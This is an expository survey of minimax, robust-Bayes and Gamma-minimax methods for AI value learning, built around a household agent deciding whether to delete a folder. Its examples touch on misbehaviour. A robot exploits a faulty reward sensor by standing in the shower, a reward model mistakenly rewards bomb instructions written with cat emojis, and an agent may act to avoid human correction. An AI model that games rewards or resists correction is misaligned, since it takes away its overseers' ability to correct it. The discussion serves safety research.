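The prior that achieves the maximum on the right is called the least favourable prior. A policy's worst-case regret is its highest Bayesian regret over all priors, so the left side describes a game in which an opponent picks the prior after seeing the policy. Bayesian regret is linear in both the prior's weights and the probabilities with which the agent picks its policies, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the game has the same value if the opponent picks first.

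*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* proves the equality for finitely many hypotheses, states and actions and a fixed number of rounds. Its hypotheses are about how the world works, but the proof relies only on linearity, so it also works for hypotheses about values. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) has a similar result for finite sets. Infinite sets need a more general theorem by Maurice Sion. As stated in *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015), the theorem requires both players to choose from convex sets, at least one of them compact, and the payoff to be convex in one player's choice, concave in the other's, and close enough to continuous in both. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) covers continuous states and actions under extra conditions on the regret.

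In the folder example, the least favourable prior assigns probability 500/501 to A, 1/501 to C and 0 to B. Under this prior, asking and deleting both have a Bayesian regret of 500/501, or about 0.998. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret deletes with probability 1/501 and otherwise asks. Its expected regret is 500/501 under both A and C, so the lowest worst-case regret equals the Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior.

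This is the prior under which the agent has the most to lose from not knowing the truth. It is not especially pessimistic, since it makes C only about twice as likely as the designer's prior did. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* looked for the least favourable prior in a problem with two actions that either succeed or fail. The prior it found treated the two actions identically and gave nearly equal weight to every success rate. That prior changed with the number of actions and with how heavily later rewards counted, which have nothing to do with what people value, so a designer who adopts a least favourable prior is not describing anyone's beliefs about people.

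### Why a bound for one prior is not enough

An average-case bound for one chosen prior covers only that prior, and the least favourable prior may be a different one. The theorem therefore doesn't make a good average-case guarantee as strong as a worst-case one.

A bound that holds under every prior does not give a worst-case guarantee if the agent has to know which prior is correct. Bubeck and Liu's bound for Thompson sampling holds under every prior, but Thompson sampling is in effect a different algorithm for each prior. Their result therefore shows that every prior has some algorithm with low average regret, while a worst-case guarantee requires a single algorithm with low regret whatever the true value function is. Such an algorithm must exist where the conditions of the minimax theorem hold, and *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) uses this kind of argument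 to prove existence. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) notes that the argument does not produce the algorithm.

A designer also cannot simply run the best policy for the least favourable prior. In the folder example, deleting and asking are equally good under that prior, so an agent that always deletes is optimal on average but has a worst-case regret of 500. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* explains that the worst-case policy may have to be a particular mixture of the policies that are optimal for the least favourable prior. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023) shows that this problem does not arise when the objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves enough to have a single best solution. Designers can often make the objective strongly convex by adding a penalty term.

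Approximate versions of these policies have done well in simulations. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* compared a minimax policy with two others, one tuned to a uniform prior and one to the least favourable prior, in worlds with five states. Across six test priors, the minimax policy was the most robust of the three.

### When every policy has a bad worst case

The main objection to worst-case bounds is that if the class of reward functions is broad enough, every policy does badly under some member of it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a result of this kind for agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of its examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's sensor, which then gives the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell from the signal alone whether people want it in the shower or the sensor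 is faulty. If it bakes cakes instead, the signal for cakes might be the faulty one.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for t steps. Let M be the largest total reward that any policy can earn under the reward function R, and let m be the smallest. The mirror image is 1 − R, which is low wherever R is high. If the class allows every possible fault in the signal, it includes a pair of faults that make R and 1 − R look identical to the agent, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases. If it earns G under R, it earns t − G under 1 − R, where the best possible total is t − m. Its regrets are therefore

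under R: M − G

under 1 − R: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

A policy's regrets under R and under its mirror image add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy under R. Applying this to the reward function with the largest M − m shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. If M is 9 and m is 1, a policy that earns 5 under R has a regret of 4 under both reward functions, while a policy that earns 8 under R has a regret of 1 under R and 7 under the mirror image.

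In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) restate the result for agents that learn from human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted signal of what people want. If designers assume nothing about how people turn values into actions, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, including the opposite of the true one.

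Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar limit from a weaker assumption. Ordinary regret depends on the units of reward: multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten without changing what the agent should do. Turner therefore defines proportional regret as

(value of the best policy − value of the agent's policy) / (value of the best policy − value of the worst policy)

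The share of attainable value that a policy loses is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Negating the reward function swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy that loses 30% under R loses 70% under −R, and the larger of the two losses is always at least 50%. This holds for any class that contains a reward function and its negation, provided that the agent's choices matter and the agent cannot learn which of the two is true. Turner uses this result to criticize Regan and Boutilier's method, which cannot give a useful bound in such a case.

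Proportional regret also ignores the size of the loss. In the folder example, the worse action under each hypothesis has a proportional regret of 1, whether the household loses 1 unit or 500. Tossing a fair coin therefore minimizes worst-case proportional regret, even though it would delete a household's only recordings half the time. Turner's 50% limit applies to the share of value lost, so the loss itself may be trivial or enormous.

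These results count less against worst-case bounds if nobody needs such a broad class. Designers rarely have to worry that people want the exact opposite of everything they appear to want. Everitt and colleagues find their own result unsurprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the signal and the truth. But to get a useful worst-case bound, a designer must rule some hypotheses out, which is a stronger claim than giving them a low probability.

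### Low average error and high regret

A more practical version of the objection concerns learned reward functions. Chatbot developers usually train a reward model to predict how much people would like an answer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. They can measure the reward model's average error on data like its training data. In a summary of their ICML paper, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error guarantees low regret after training on the reward model. This error is averaged over situations in the data, whereas Bayesian regret is averaged over value hypotheses.

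They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. Here ε is a fraction of the range of rewards, and L is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. They show that any distribution that covers every situation and action is safe if ε is small enough. They derive a sufficient value of ε that is proportional to the probability of the rarest case in the data and within a factor of √2 of the best possible. If a chatbot can give a million different answers, all equally common in the data, and L is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 to meet this bound. If some answers are rarer than others, it must be even lower.

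When developers fix ε in advance, an average error below ε does not guarantee a safe policy. Suppose a harmful way of answering makes up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward model could give it the highest score and be exactly right about everything else. The model's average error would still be below ε, but the policy that maximises its score would be harmful. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data might contain many harmful answers in ordinary English but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward model could mistakenly reward the emoji version, and the chatbot would learn to use it.

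Collecting different data does not always help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no situations and actions in common, no distribution can give all of them a probability above ε. With ε at 1%, a hundred such policies make every distribution unsafe. A common precaution is to penalise the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. Fluri and colleagues prove that this can also fail if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer that the original model was sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this condition to hold for real language models, which concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

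These results also concern the worst-case reward model. A single bad model with a low average error makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They conclude that such uses require some minimal guarantee of safety. A supporter of averaging could argue from the same theorems that if almost no realistic method can meet a standard, designers need a different one. The theorems cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether people can choose not to deploy the system.

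### Narrower classes, safe defaults and questions

Supporters of worst-case bounds have three main replies, each of which gives the agent something it lacks in the impossibility proofs. The most direct is to restrict the class of possible reward functions. Syed and Schapire assume that designers know whether each feature is good or bad, even if they don't know how much it matters. This excludes the negation of any reward function that matters. If designers also listed the negative of every feature, any gain on one feature would be a loss on its negative, so the agent could still match the expert but could not guarantee doing better.

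Everitt and colleagues restrict the class in another way, by assuming that the signal is reliable in certain states, such as when the robot is back in the lab, and wrong in only a limited number of others. They show that even then, Bayesian agents that try to allow for faulty signals can suffer almost the maximum regret. They propose quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the states that look good instead of going to the one that looks best. If 1,000 states look good and at most 10 of them are faulty, the agent ends up in a faulty one at most 1% of the time.

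A worst-case bound over a restricted class of reward functions gives no protection if the designer has ruled out the true one, just as a Bayesian agent cannot learn a hypothesis that its prior omits. The designer therefore doesn't need to assign the right probabilities to the reward functions, but must still decide which ones to include. Guarding against every prior in a set is a compromise that uses some information about those probabilities.

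A safe default action can also keep worst-case regret low, as asking does in the folder example and copying the expert does for Syed and Schapire. Turner considers a default that works in many settings, which is to avoid irreversible actions until people can correct the agent. If people correct the agent after t steps, and it can always return to its starting state within k steps, its worst-case proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k). Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. With γ at 0.99 and k at 5, the bound is 14% if the correction comes after 10 steps and 65% if it comes after 100.

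This avoids the 50% limit because the agent eventually learns the true reward function. The result requires that people can replace the agent's policy with the best one, an assumption Turner calls optimistic, partly because the agent may act to avoid correction. It also requires that the agent's early actions are reversible. Turner gives an example in which an unavoidable irreversible choice at the start rules out any useful bound, even if people correct the agent one step later. An agent that must either keep or delete the folder today, with nobody to ask, faces a similar choice.

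Letting the agent ask questions reduces worst-case regret by shrinking the class of possible reward functions. In Regan and Boutilier's procedure, the agent asks whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its possible range, so either answer cuts that range in half. To choose a question, the agent looks at its current policy and the policy an opponent would choose to maximize the agent's regret, then asks about the reward that is both uncertain and important to one of those two policies.

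They tested this on 20 random planning problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the agent's worst-case regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 questions, so its policy was provably optimal. Its policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50. The ranges for the rewards still had 68% of their original total length, but the remaining uncertainty no longer affected the decision. A larger problem, about dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 rewards. Worst-case regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards. When the agent chose questions using maximin reward instead, it asked about 68% of the rewards and its policies were worse.

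The main weakness of these experiments is that the simulated users answered every question correctly and asking carried no penalty. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to future work. In their procedure, a single wrong answer permanently removes the true reward function from the class, so every bound the agent computes afterwards applies to a class without it. A Bayesian agent whose human model allows for mistakes would only lower the probability of the true function, and could recover after further answers.

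## The case for guarding against a set of priors

A designer who cannot tell whether the probability of irreplaceable recordings is 0.1% or 0.14% may still be confident that it is below 5%. A single prior claims more than this designer knows, and a bound for every value function makes no use of the 5% limit. Robust Bayes is the position in between. The designer writes down an ambiguity set, meaning all the priors that seem reasonable, and the agent picks the policy whose highest Bayesian regret over that set is lowest:

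min over policies, max over priors p in Γ, of Σ p(θ) R(θ)

Statisticians call this rule Γ-minimax, where Γ is the ambiguity set. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic (2022), in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors*, trace it to Robbins in 1951 and describe it as a game in which the opponent may pick only priors from Γ. The two earlier positions are its extremes. If Γ contains a single prior, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian, and if Γ contains every prior, it minimises worst-case regret.

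*Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) proposes the rule for knowledge too vague to fix a single prior, and defines Γ by limits on probabilities or averages. In the folder example, a designer might say that 9.9% of households are mildly fond of some files and that between 0.05% and 0.2% have irreplaceable recordings. The highest Bayesian regret is then 0.198 + 0.002 × 500 = 1.198 for deleting the folder at once and 0.9005 for asking first, so the agent asks. If the upper limit were 0.13%, the highest regret for deleting would fall to 0.848 and the agent would delete.

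One reason to guard against a set of priors is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) gives the standard illustration, the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because it would have to be both below and above one half. A set of probabilities can explain it, because the set can include a bad mix for either colour. Similarly, a survey of a million households and a designer's guess might both put hypothesis C at 0.1%, and a Bayesian agent that decides only once would treat the two alike.

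Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that judging a policy by its worst-case average over a set of priors has its own axioms, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) describes as natural. This answers a possible objection from people who favour averaging, that a coherent agent needs a single prior. The complete class theorem is not an objection to the rule either, because where the minimax theorem holds, a Γ-minimax policy is also a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior in the set.

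With several priors, the choice between reward and regret can change the agent's policy. Lim and Park explain that the two lead to the same policy under one prior, but that the benchmark used to measure regret changes from prior to prior. Suppose the family is deciding between a weekend at home worth 1 and a hiking trip worth 100 if they like hiking and 0 if they don't, and the chance that they like it is between 0.5% and 50%. The trip's expected reward could be as low as 0.5, so an agent that maximises the lowest expected reward stays at home. But staying at home has an expected regret of up to 49.5, while the trip's is at most 0.995, so an agent that minimises the highest expected regret goes hiking.

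### Contaminating the prior

One common ambiguity set mixes the designer's prior p with an unknown error. Every prior in the set has the form

(1 − ε)p + εq

where ε is the share of the prior that the designer distrusts and q is any distribution from a chosen class. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. If q can be any distribution over A, B and C, the opponent puts all of it on whichever hypothesis is worst for the agent's action. The highest Bayesian regrets are

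deleting at once: (1 − ε) × 0.698 + ε × 500

asking first: (1 − ε) × 0.9 + ε × 1

These are equal when ε is about 0.04%, so an agent that distrusts its prior by more than that asks before deleting. If the agent can randomise, it switches at almost the same point to a policy that deletes with probability 1/501 and otherwise asks.

Allowing for contamination can also help when the designer listed a hypothesis but wrongly ruled it out. Suppose the designer gave C a probability of zero and added the missing thousandth to A. An averaging agent would delete the folder however large the loss under C, but an agent that allows for contamination would ask if ε exceeded about 0.14%. Allowing for contamination would still not protect against a hypothesis that nobody had listed.

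### Sets defined by a distance

Distributionally robust optimization applies the same rule to sets built around a best guess. The designer chooses a prior p, a measure of distance and a radius ρ, and the agent guards against every prior q within that radius of p. The table lists several common sets and, for each, the size at which the agent in the folder example switches from deleting to asking.

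| Set | Priors q that it contains | Size at which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | no event's probability differs by more than ρ | ρ = 0.0004 |
| KL | Σ q(θ) ln(q(θ)/p(θ)) ≤ ρ | ρ = 0.000075 |
| χ² | Σ (q(θ) − p(θ))²/p(θ) ≤ ρ | ρ = 0.00017 |
| Wasserstein | moving probability to turn p into q costs at most ρ | ρ = 0.004 |
| Density ratio | q(θ)/p(θ) ≤ 1/α | 1/α = 1.43 |

In every row, the agent switches once the set includes a prior that gives C a probability of about 0.14%, even though the sizes look very different. An averaging agent switches at the same threshold.

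The Wasserstein set also requires a distance between hypotheses. The size of a change is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves, so confusing two similar value functions counts as a smaller error than confusing two very different ones. The figure in the table assumes that A and B are 1 apart and that C is 10 from each of them. Wasserstein and total variation sets can give weight to a listed hypothesis whose probability under p is zero, but KL, χ² and density-ratio sets cannot.

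The choice of distance matters more when p makes C extremely rare. Suppose p gives C a probability of one in a million. Raising it to 0.14% takes a total variation distance of 0.0014, a KL divergence of about 0.009, a χ² distance of about 2, and a density ratio of 1,400. A designer who picks a χ² or density-ratio set therefore trusts the prior's smallest probabilities much more, perhaps without noticing, than one who picks a total variation or KL set.

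For a small χ² set, the highest average loss has a simple form:

average loss under p + √(ρ × variance of the loss under p)

The standard deviation of the regret is 15.8 for deleting and 0.3 for asking, so the same radius adds about fifty times as much to the figure for deleting.

### The KL formula

For a loss L that has an upper limit, the highest average over a KL set is

infimum over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E[exp(L/λ)]

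where E is the average under p. In the folder example, L is an action's regret under each hypothesis. The number λ acts as a price, in units of loss, for each nat by which the opponent departs from p. The first term, λρ, is the opponent's full allowance valued at that price. The second term is an average that gives extra weight to large losses. When λ is very large, it is close to the ordinary average of L, and as λ approaches zero, it approaches the largest loss that p considers possible.

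The formula comes from an inequality that holds for every prior q and every price:

average loss under q ≤ λ × KL(q‖p) + λ log E[exp(L/λ)]

Every q in the set has a KL divergence of at most ρ, so each λ gives a valid upper bound, and the infimum over λ is the tightest. Watson and Holmes derive the prior that attains this tightest bound. This prior multiplies each p(θ) by exp(L(θ)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one.

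At the radius in the table, the best λ for deleting is about 1,450. The first term is then 0.109 and the second is 0.795, so the highest average regret is 0.904, the same as for asking. The least favourable prior puts C at 0.141% and barely changes A or B. If losses are unbounded and heavy-tailed, the exponential can have an infinite average at every λ, and the formula then gives no useful bound.

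### Tail averages and population groups

The highest average loss over the density-ratio set is a familiar measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, and it equals the highest average loss over all priors whose density ratio to p is at most 1/α. This is because the opponent wants to put as much weight as possible on the most harmful hypothesis, but can give it at most 1/α times its original probability. The opponent raises that hypothesis to the limit, then the next most harmful one, and so on until the weights add up to one. The new prior then covers exactly the most harmful fraction α of the original probability.

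With α at 10%, B and C make up the worst tenth of cases for deleting. Their weights rise from 0.099 and 0.001 to 0.99 and 0.01, so the CVaR of deleting is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 500 = 6.98, compared with 1 for asking. Watson and Holmes suggest finding the first level at which the best action changes, which here is an α of about 70%.

Another kind of set suits a prior that describes a population. Suppose a tenth of the million households are older, and 0.55% of these have irreplaceable recordings, compared with 0.05% of the rest. The overall figure is still 0.1%. If the designer doubts that the mix of ages will stay the same, Γ can contain every mixture of the two groups. Average regret is linear in the mixture, so its highest value is the average regret of the worse-off group. For deleting, this is 2.948, among older households. For asking, it is 0.9005, among the rest. Asking has the lower maximum,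 so an agent that must treat everyone alike asks. Machine learning engineers use the same idea when they train a model to minimize the average loss of its worst group.

If the agent can tell the groups apart, it can do better by asking only the older households. This policy has an average regret of about 0.49, compared with 0.698 for deleting every folder. Worst-group weighting still averages within each group, though, so it does not protect a household whose values are rare in its group. If the designer made every household its own group, the rule would become worst-case regret again.

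### Before and after feedback arrives

A Bayesian agent does equally well whether it plans before seeing any feedback or decides afterwards. An agent with a set of priors may reach different decisions in the two cases. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe an agent that must predict whether a variable is 0 or 1. It knows that the probability of 1 is two thirds, and it will see a signal whose relation to the variable is completely unknown. Before the signal, the best worst-case plan is to predict 1 regardless of the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. After seeing any signal, the agent prefers to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

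The same thing happens in the folder example if the designer trusts the prior over A, B and C but has no idea which human model is right. Before a message arrives, the agent's best plan is to ignore the message and delete the folder, with a Bayesian regret of 0.698. Any plan that sometimes asks does worse if the messages turn out to carry no information. If the household then says "clear out the old stuff", the message might be one that only households of type A send, or only those of type C. When the agent updates its priors one at a time, the resulting set contains every distribution over the three hypotheses, so the agent guards against all of them and asks.

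Statisticians call this widening of the set dilation. The agent can work out beforehand that it would ask after any message. If the prior is right, its average regret rises from 0.698 to 0.9. By its own calculation before the message arrives, it should be willing to give up 0.2 units to avoid reading what the household says. This is an example of Neth's point that agents with sets of priors may refuse free information, an awkward property in a system meant to learn from people.

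Grünwald and Halpern attribute the disagreement to confusing two games. In the first, the opponent chooses a distribution before the agent sees the signal, and the agent's original plan is still right after it sees the signal. In the second, the opponent chooses again after the signal, so the agent is right to respond to the wider set. A household with a fixed but unknown way of talking resembles the first game, while a person who changes what their words mean to suit the occasion is closer to the second.

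The disagreement disappears if the set is "rectangular", a condition due to Epstein and Schneider. Each of the agent's priors, together with a human model, gives a probability for each message and a posterior after it. A rectangular set contains every combination of these message probabilities with a posterior for each message, even if the posteriors come from different priors. But a designer who adds the missing combinations to make a set rectangular may end up guarding against priors they had excluded.

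*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which a policy is equally likely to harm people or help them, in either case by between 1 and 3 units. The decision maker also believes that the average effect is zero, so the possible harm and benefit must be the same size. Approving the policy therefore has an expected value of zero under every prior in the set. Suppose a study will reveal whether the policy harms or helps, but not by how much. After bad news, the worst case is a harm of 3, and after good news, it is a benefit of 1. An agent that judges by the worst case after each result would therefore value the policy at an average loss of 1, although it valued the policy at zero before the study. That loss corresponds to a prior that pairs a harm of 3 with a benefit of 1, which the decision maker had ruled out.

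Lim then identifies the sets that avoid this problem, among those whose priors all make the same predictions about the data. These sets fix the probability of everything the data could reveal and leave open only how to divide it among hypotheses that the data cannot tell apart. In the folder example, suppose messages can distinguish A from B and C but can never distinguish B from C. The designer could fix A at 90% and set limits on how B and C share the other 10%. A KL or contamination set for that share would qualify, but a KL set around the whole prior generally would not. Even when a set qualifies, the plan made beforehand can differ from the choice made afterwards, as *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) shows for choices between two policies. The later choice is more cautious but no longer relies on excluded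 priors.

A more basic difficulty is that pure worst-case agents can fail to learn from data. Lim and Park note that if every hypothesis gives the data some probability, updating each prior in the set of all priors returns the same set. The agent therefore never learns anything, so it has to commit to a plan in advance. Lim and Park propose checking such a plan by finding the least favourable prior, updating it on the data, and asking whether anyone would be comfortable acting on the result.

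### Hypotheses that are themselves sets

In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent can learn which set is right. These sets, which philosophers and statisticians call credal sets, are usually closed and convex. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2020 introduction to the theory by Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor.

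*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) considers an agent that repeatedly picks one of several actions. Each action has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions, which the agent does not know. In every round, an opponent picks a distribution from the chosen action's set. Suppose action 1 succeeds with a probability between 40% and 80%, and action 2 with a probability between 50% and 60%. The best guaranteed success rate is 50%, from action 2, and regret measures how far the agent falls short of that. An agent that succeeds half the time has no regret, even if action 1 would have succeeded 80% of the time. For some classes of hypotheses, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves an upper bound on its regret.

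The benchmark is deliberately modest. The learner has to discover the credal set, but it need only match the set's worst-case value. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* compares this with earlier work in which the learner is told the set but must compete with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

A set of priors is attractive for value learning mainly because a hypothesis can be true without being complete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes hypotheses that predict the results of only one recommended action in each situation. Each gives a minimum for the expected reward plus a score for the next situation, and leaves everything else open. A household's agent might hypothesize that asking before deleting always turns out tolerably well, without any theory of why people keep old recordings. An ordinary Bayesian agent would need a probability for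 every detail. One of the agent's hypotheses must still be true, and these models, like the Thompson sampling bounds, assume that the agent can calculate the value of what it observes.

### Who chooses the set

Critics object that using a set of priors Γ only replaces the problem of choosing a prior with that of choosing the set. A designer who cannot defend 0.1% against 0.14% as the probability of C can hardly defend a contamination level of 0.03% against 0.05%, and what happens to the folder again depends on the answer. Putting probabilities on the candidate priors does not help, because averaging over them produces a single prior again. Grünwald and Halpern reply that some problems have natural hard limits, such as puzzles whose rules make certain events impossible. Human values seldom come with such rules.

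The list of hypotheses can matter as much as the radius. Suppose we add hypothesis D, under which asking the question does harm because it reveals the folder to a relative who was not meant to know about it. Asking has a regret of 500 under D, and p gives D a probability of zero. Contamination now adds 500ε to the highest regret of each action, so an agent that has to pick one of them goes back to deleting at every ε below 1.

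The sizes of the losses raise the same problem. Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, note that changing the prior is a special case of changing the loss function, because the average multiplies the two together. If the loss under C were above 702 instead of 500, the averaging agent would ask even without an ambiguity set. A designer who guards against errors in the 0.1% but takes the 500 as given is only partly protected. Watson and Holmes acknowledge that their methods treat the loss function as known.

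One reply is to set the radius from data, using a survey's margin of error if the prior describes a population. If a survey of 1,000 households finds one with irreplaceable recordings, the true rate could be as high as 0.56% at the usual 95% level. An agent that guards against this whole range asks. To bring the upper limit below 0.14%, the designer would need to survey about 34,000 households and find the same rate of one in a thousand. This approach handles sampling error well, but it does not cover biased samples or a wrong human model, which may be much larger sources of error.

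Calibration is harder when the prior describes a belief about one fixed truth. Watson and Holmes discuss a proposal by Hansen and Sargent to include every model that a statistical test could easily confuse with p with the available data. The designer must still decide what "easily" means. Watson and Holmes suggest capping the KL radius at the point where the least favourable distribution puts 99% of its weight on 1% of the simulated cases, but they call the choice of radius an open problem.

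More data may not help if it is about the wrong thing. In an example from Abraham and Cadre, a planner chooses the height of a dam from records of peak water levels, without knowing exactly how to weigh construction costs against floods. After 100 simulated observations, the best height ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 metres, depending on the loss function. Further observations would have left the range about as wide, because water levels don't show how to weigh floods against construction costs. An agent with excellent data about the world but little about what people want has the same problem.

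Another reply is to report how the decision changes as the radius grows, instead of choosing a single radius. Watson and Holmes recommend plotting this. In one of their examples, a health service must decide whether to fund a vaccine. Keeping the existing treatment has a slightly lower expected loss but a much wider spread of outcomes, so even a very small KL radius makes vaccination look better. When they instead reweight the simulated outcomes at random, the existing treatment is still more likely to be the better choice. The results differ because the KL analysis considers the most damaging errors within the radius, while random errors are as likely to help as to hurt.

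Such reports also show whether a change of decision matters. In the second example, on breast cancer screening, small changes to the model alter which schedule is best, but similar schedules have almost the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one adds little loss. With deleting the folder, however, an error in the prior can raise the regret steeply. A report like this can help a designer who has time to read it, but it doesn't give an agent a way to choose an action when nobody is available to interpret the plot.

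A designer can also find the smallest error in the prior that would change the decision and ask whether an error that large is plausible. In the folder example, that error is 0.04 percentage points. Almost nobody could claim to know a household's values that precisely, so the agent should ask, and the designer never has to choose an exact radius. If the loss under C were 5 instead of 500, the prior would have to be off by about 12 percentage points before asking became the better choice, and a designer with a decent survey might reasonably rule that out. This reply is the most convincing because it replaces a precise estimate with a rough comparison, but it doesn't settle the decision when the plausible errors fall on both sides of the threshold.

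It is also impractical for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, each with its own threshold. Such an agent needs a fixed radius, which the designer can choose by looking at what it implies. With a total variation radius of 5%, for instance, the agent deletes the folder only if the regret under C would be less than about 15. A designer may find that figure easier to judge than a distance between distributions. But a radius chosen this way reflects how much caution the designer wants, not an estimate of how wrong the prior might be.

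## How fast an averaged bound weakens as the prior goes wrong

A designer who relies on a single prior, instead of guarding against a set of them, still needs to know how much harm an error in it could do. Theorists have answered this most fully in the favourable case where losses are bounded and the human model is correct. The results in this section assume both.

### Dividing by the prior probability

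The simplest result takes one line of algebra. Bayesian regret is a sum of terms p(θ)R(θ), none of which is negative. If the sum is at most b, then each term is at most b, so

R(θ) ≤ b / p(θ)

In the folder example, deleting at once has a Bayesian regret of 0.698, and hypothesis C has a probability of 0.001. Dividing the regret by the probability gives a bound of 698 on the regret under C, which is actually 500. The bound is exact only if C accounts for all of the average regret. For asking first, the same division gives a bound of 900, although the actual regret under C is zero.

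The same reasoning applies when comparing two priors. If a prior q gives no hypothesis more than c times the probability that p gives it, the Bayesian regret under q is at most c × b. A designer who is sure that no probability in the prior is too low by more than a factor of two can therefore rely on a bound twice the averaged one.

Dividing the average bound by an action's prior probability weakens it most when a confident prior gives that action little chance of being best. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, Russo and Van Roy's average bound was 339 with an even prior and 62 with a 99% favourite. With the even prior, dividing by 0.1 gives a bound of 3,390 whichever action is best. With the confident prior, the bound is 63 if the favourite is best and about 56,000 if any of the other nine actions is. The larger bound is useless because the agent cannot lose more than 10,000.

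### Two actions and two hypotheses

Liu and Li work out how Thompson sampling's regret grows in the smallest nontrivial problem, with two actions and two hypotheses. Let p be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Over T rounds, the largest possible regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to one. They prove lower bounds of the same order in both cases. Dividing Bubeck and Liu's general bound by p would give √T/p, which grows too fast as p shrinks. If p falls by a factor of 100, this bound rises by a factor of 100, but the worst regret rises only by a factor of 10. Dividing Russo and Van Roy's bound by p gives the right order up to a logarithmic factor, because their bound is already smaller for a confident prior.

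In the hard case for a poor prior, action 2 succeeds half the time under both hypotheses. Action 1 succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under the true hypothesis and ½ − Δ under the false one. Only action 1 provides evidence about which hypothesis is true, but Thompson sampling takes it only when it draws the true hypothesis, which at first happens with probability p. Over T rounds, it therefore tries action 1 about pT times, and each try provides about 8Δ² nats of evidence. Liu and Li set Δ to 1/√(8pT), so those tries together provide about one nat, and the agent still favors the false hypothesis when the rounds run out. If p is 1% and T is 10,000, Δ is about 0.035, and an agent that never took action 1 would expect about 354 fewer successes than one that always took it.

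The upper bound relies on a property of Bayes' rule. When a hypothesis is true, the reciprocal of its posterior probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its value now. Suppose the true hypothesis has a probability of 0.1 and predicts success 60% of the time, while the false one predicts success 40% of the time. A success raises the true hypothesis's probability to 1/7, and a failure lowers it to 1/14.5. Successes occur 60% of the time, so the expected reciprocal is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 14.5 = 10, the same as before.

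Because the average reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability stays at 1/p, the chance that unlucky data ever reduce that probability from p to a lower level B is at most B/p. For example, a true hypothesis that starts at 1% has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to 0.1%.

Liu and Li follow the posterior until it has either risen by half or fallen to B. Waiting for one of these adds regret of order 1/(BΔ). If the posterior falls to B, the agent might lose Δ in every remaining round, so this possibility adds at most (B/p) × ΔT. When B is chosen to balance these two amounts, each is of order √(T/p). If the posterior rises by half, Liu and Li repeat the argument from the higher probability. Each repetition adds less regret than the one before, so the total stays of the same order until the posterior reaches one third, after which they use a separate argument.

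The two bounds grow at the same rate but differ greatly in size. For a p of 1% and 10,000 rounds, Liu and Li's lower bound on regret in the hard case is just 4, while their upper bound is above a million. A designer can use these results to see how sensitive Thompson sampling is to its prior, but not to certify a particular system.

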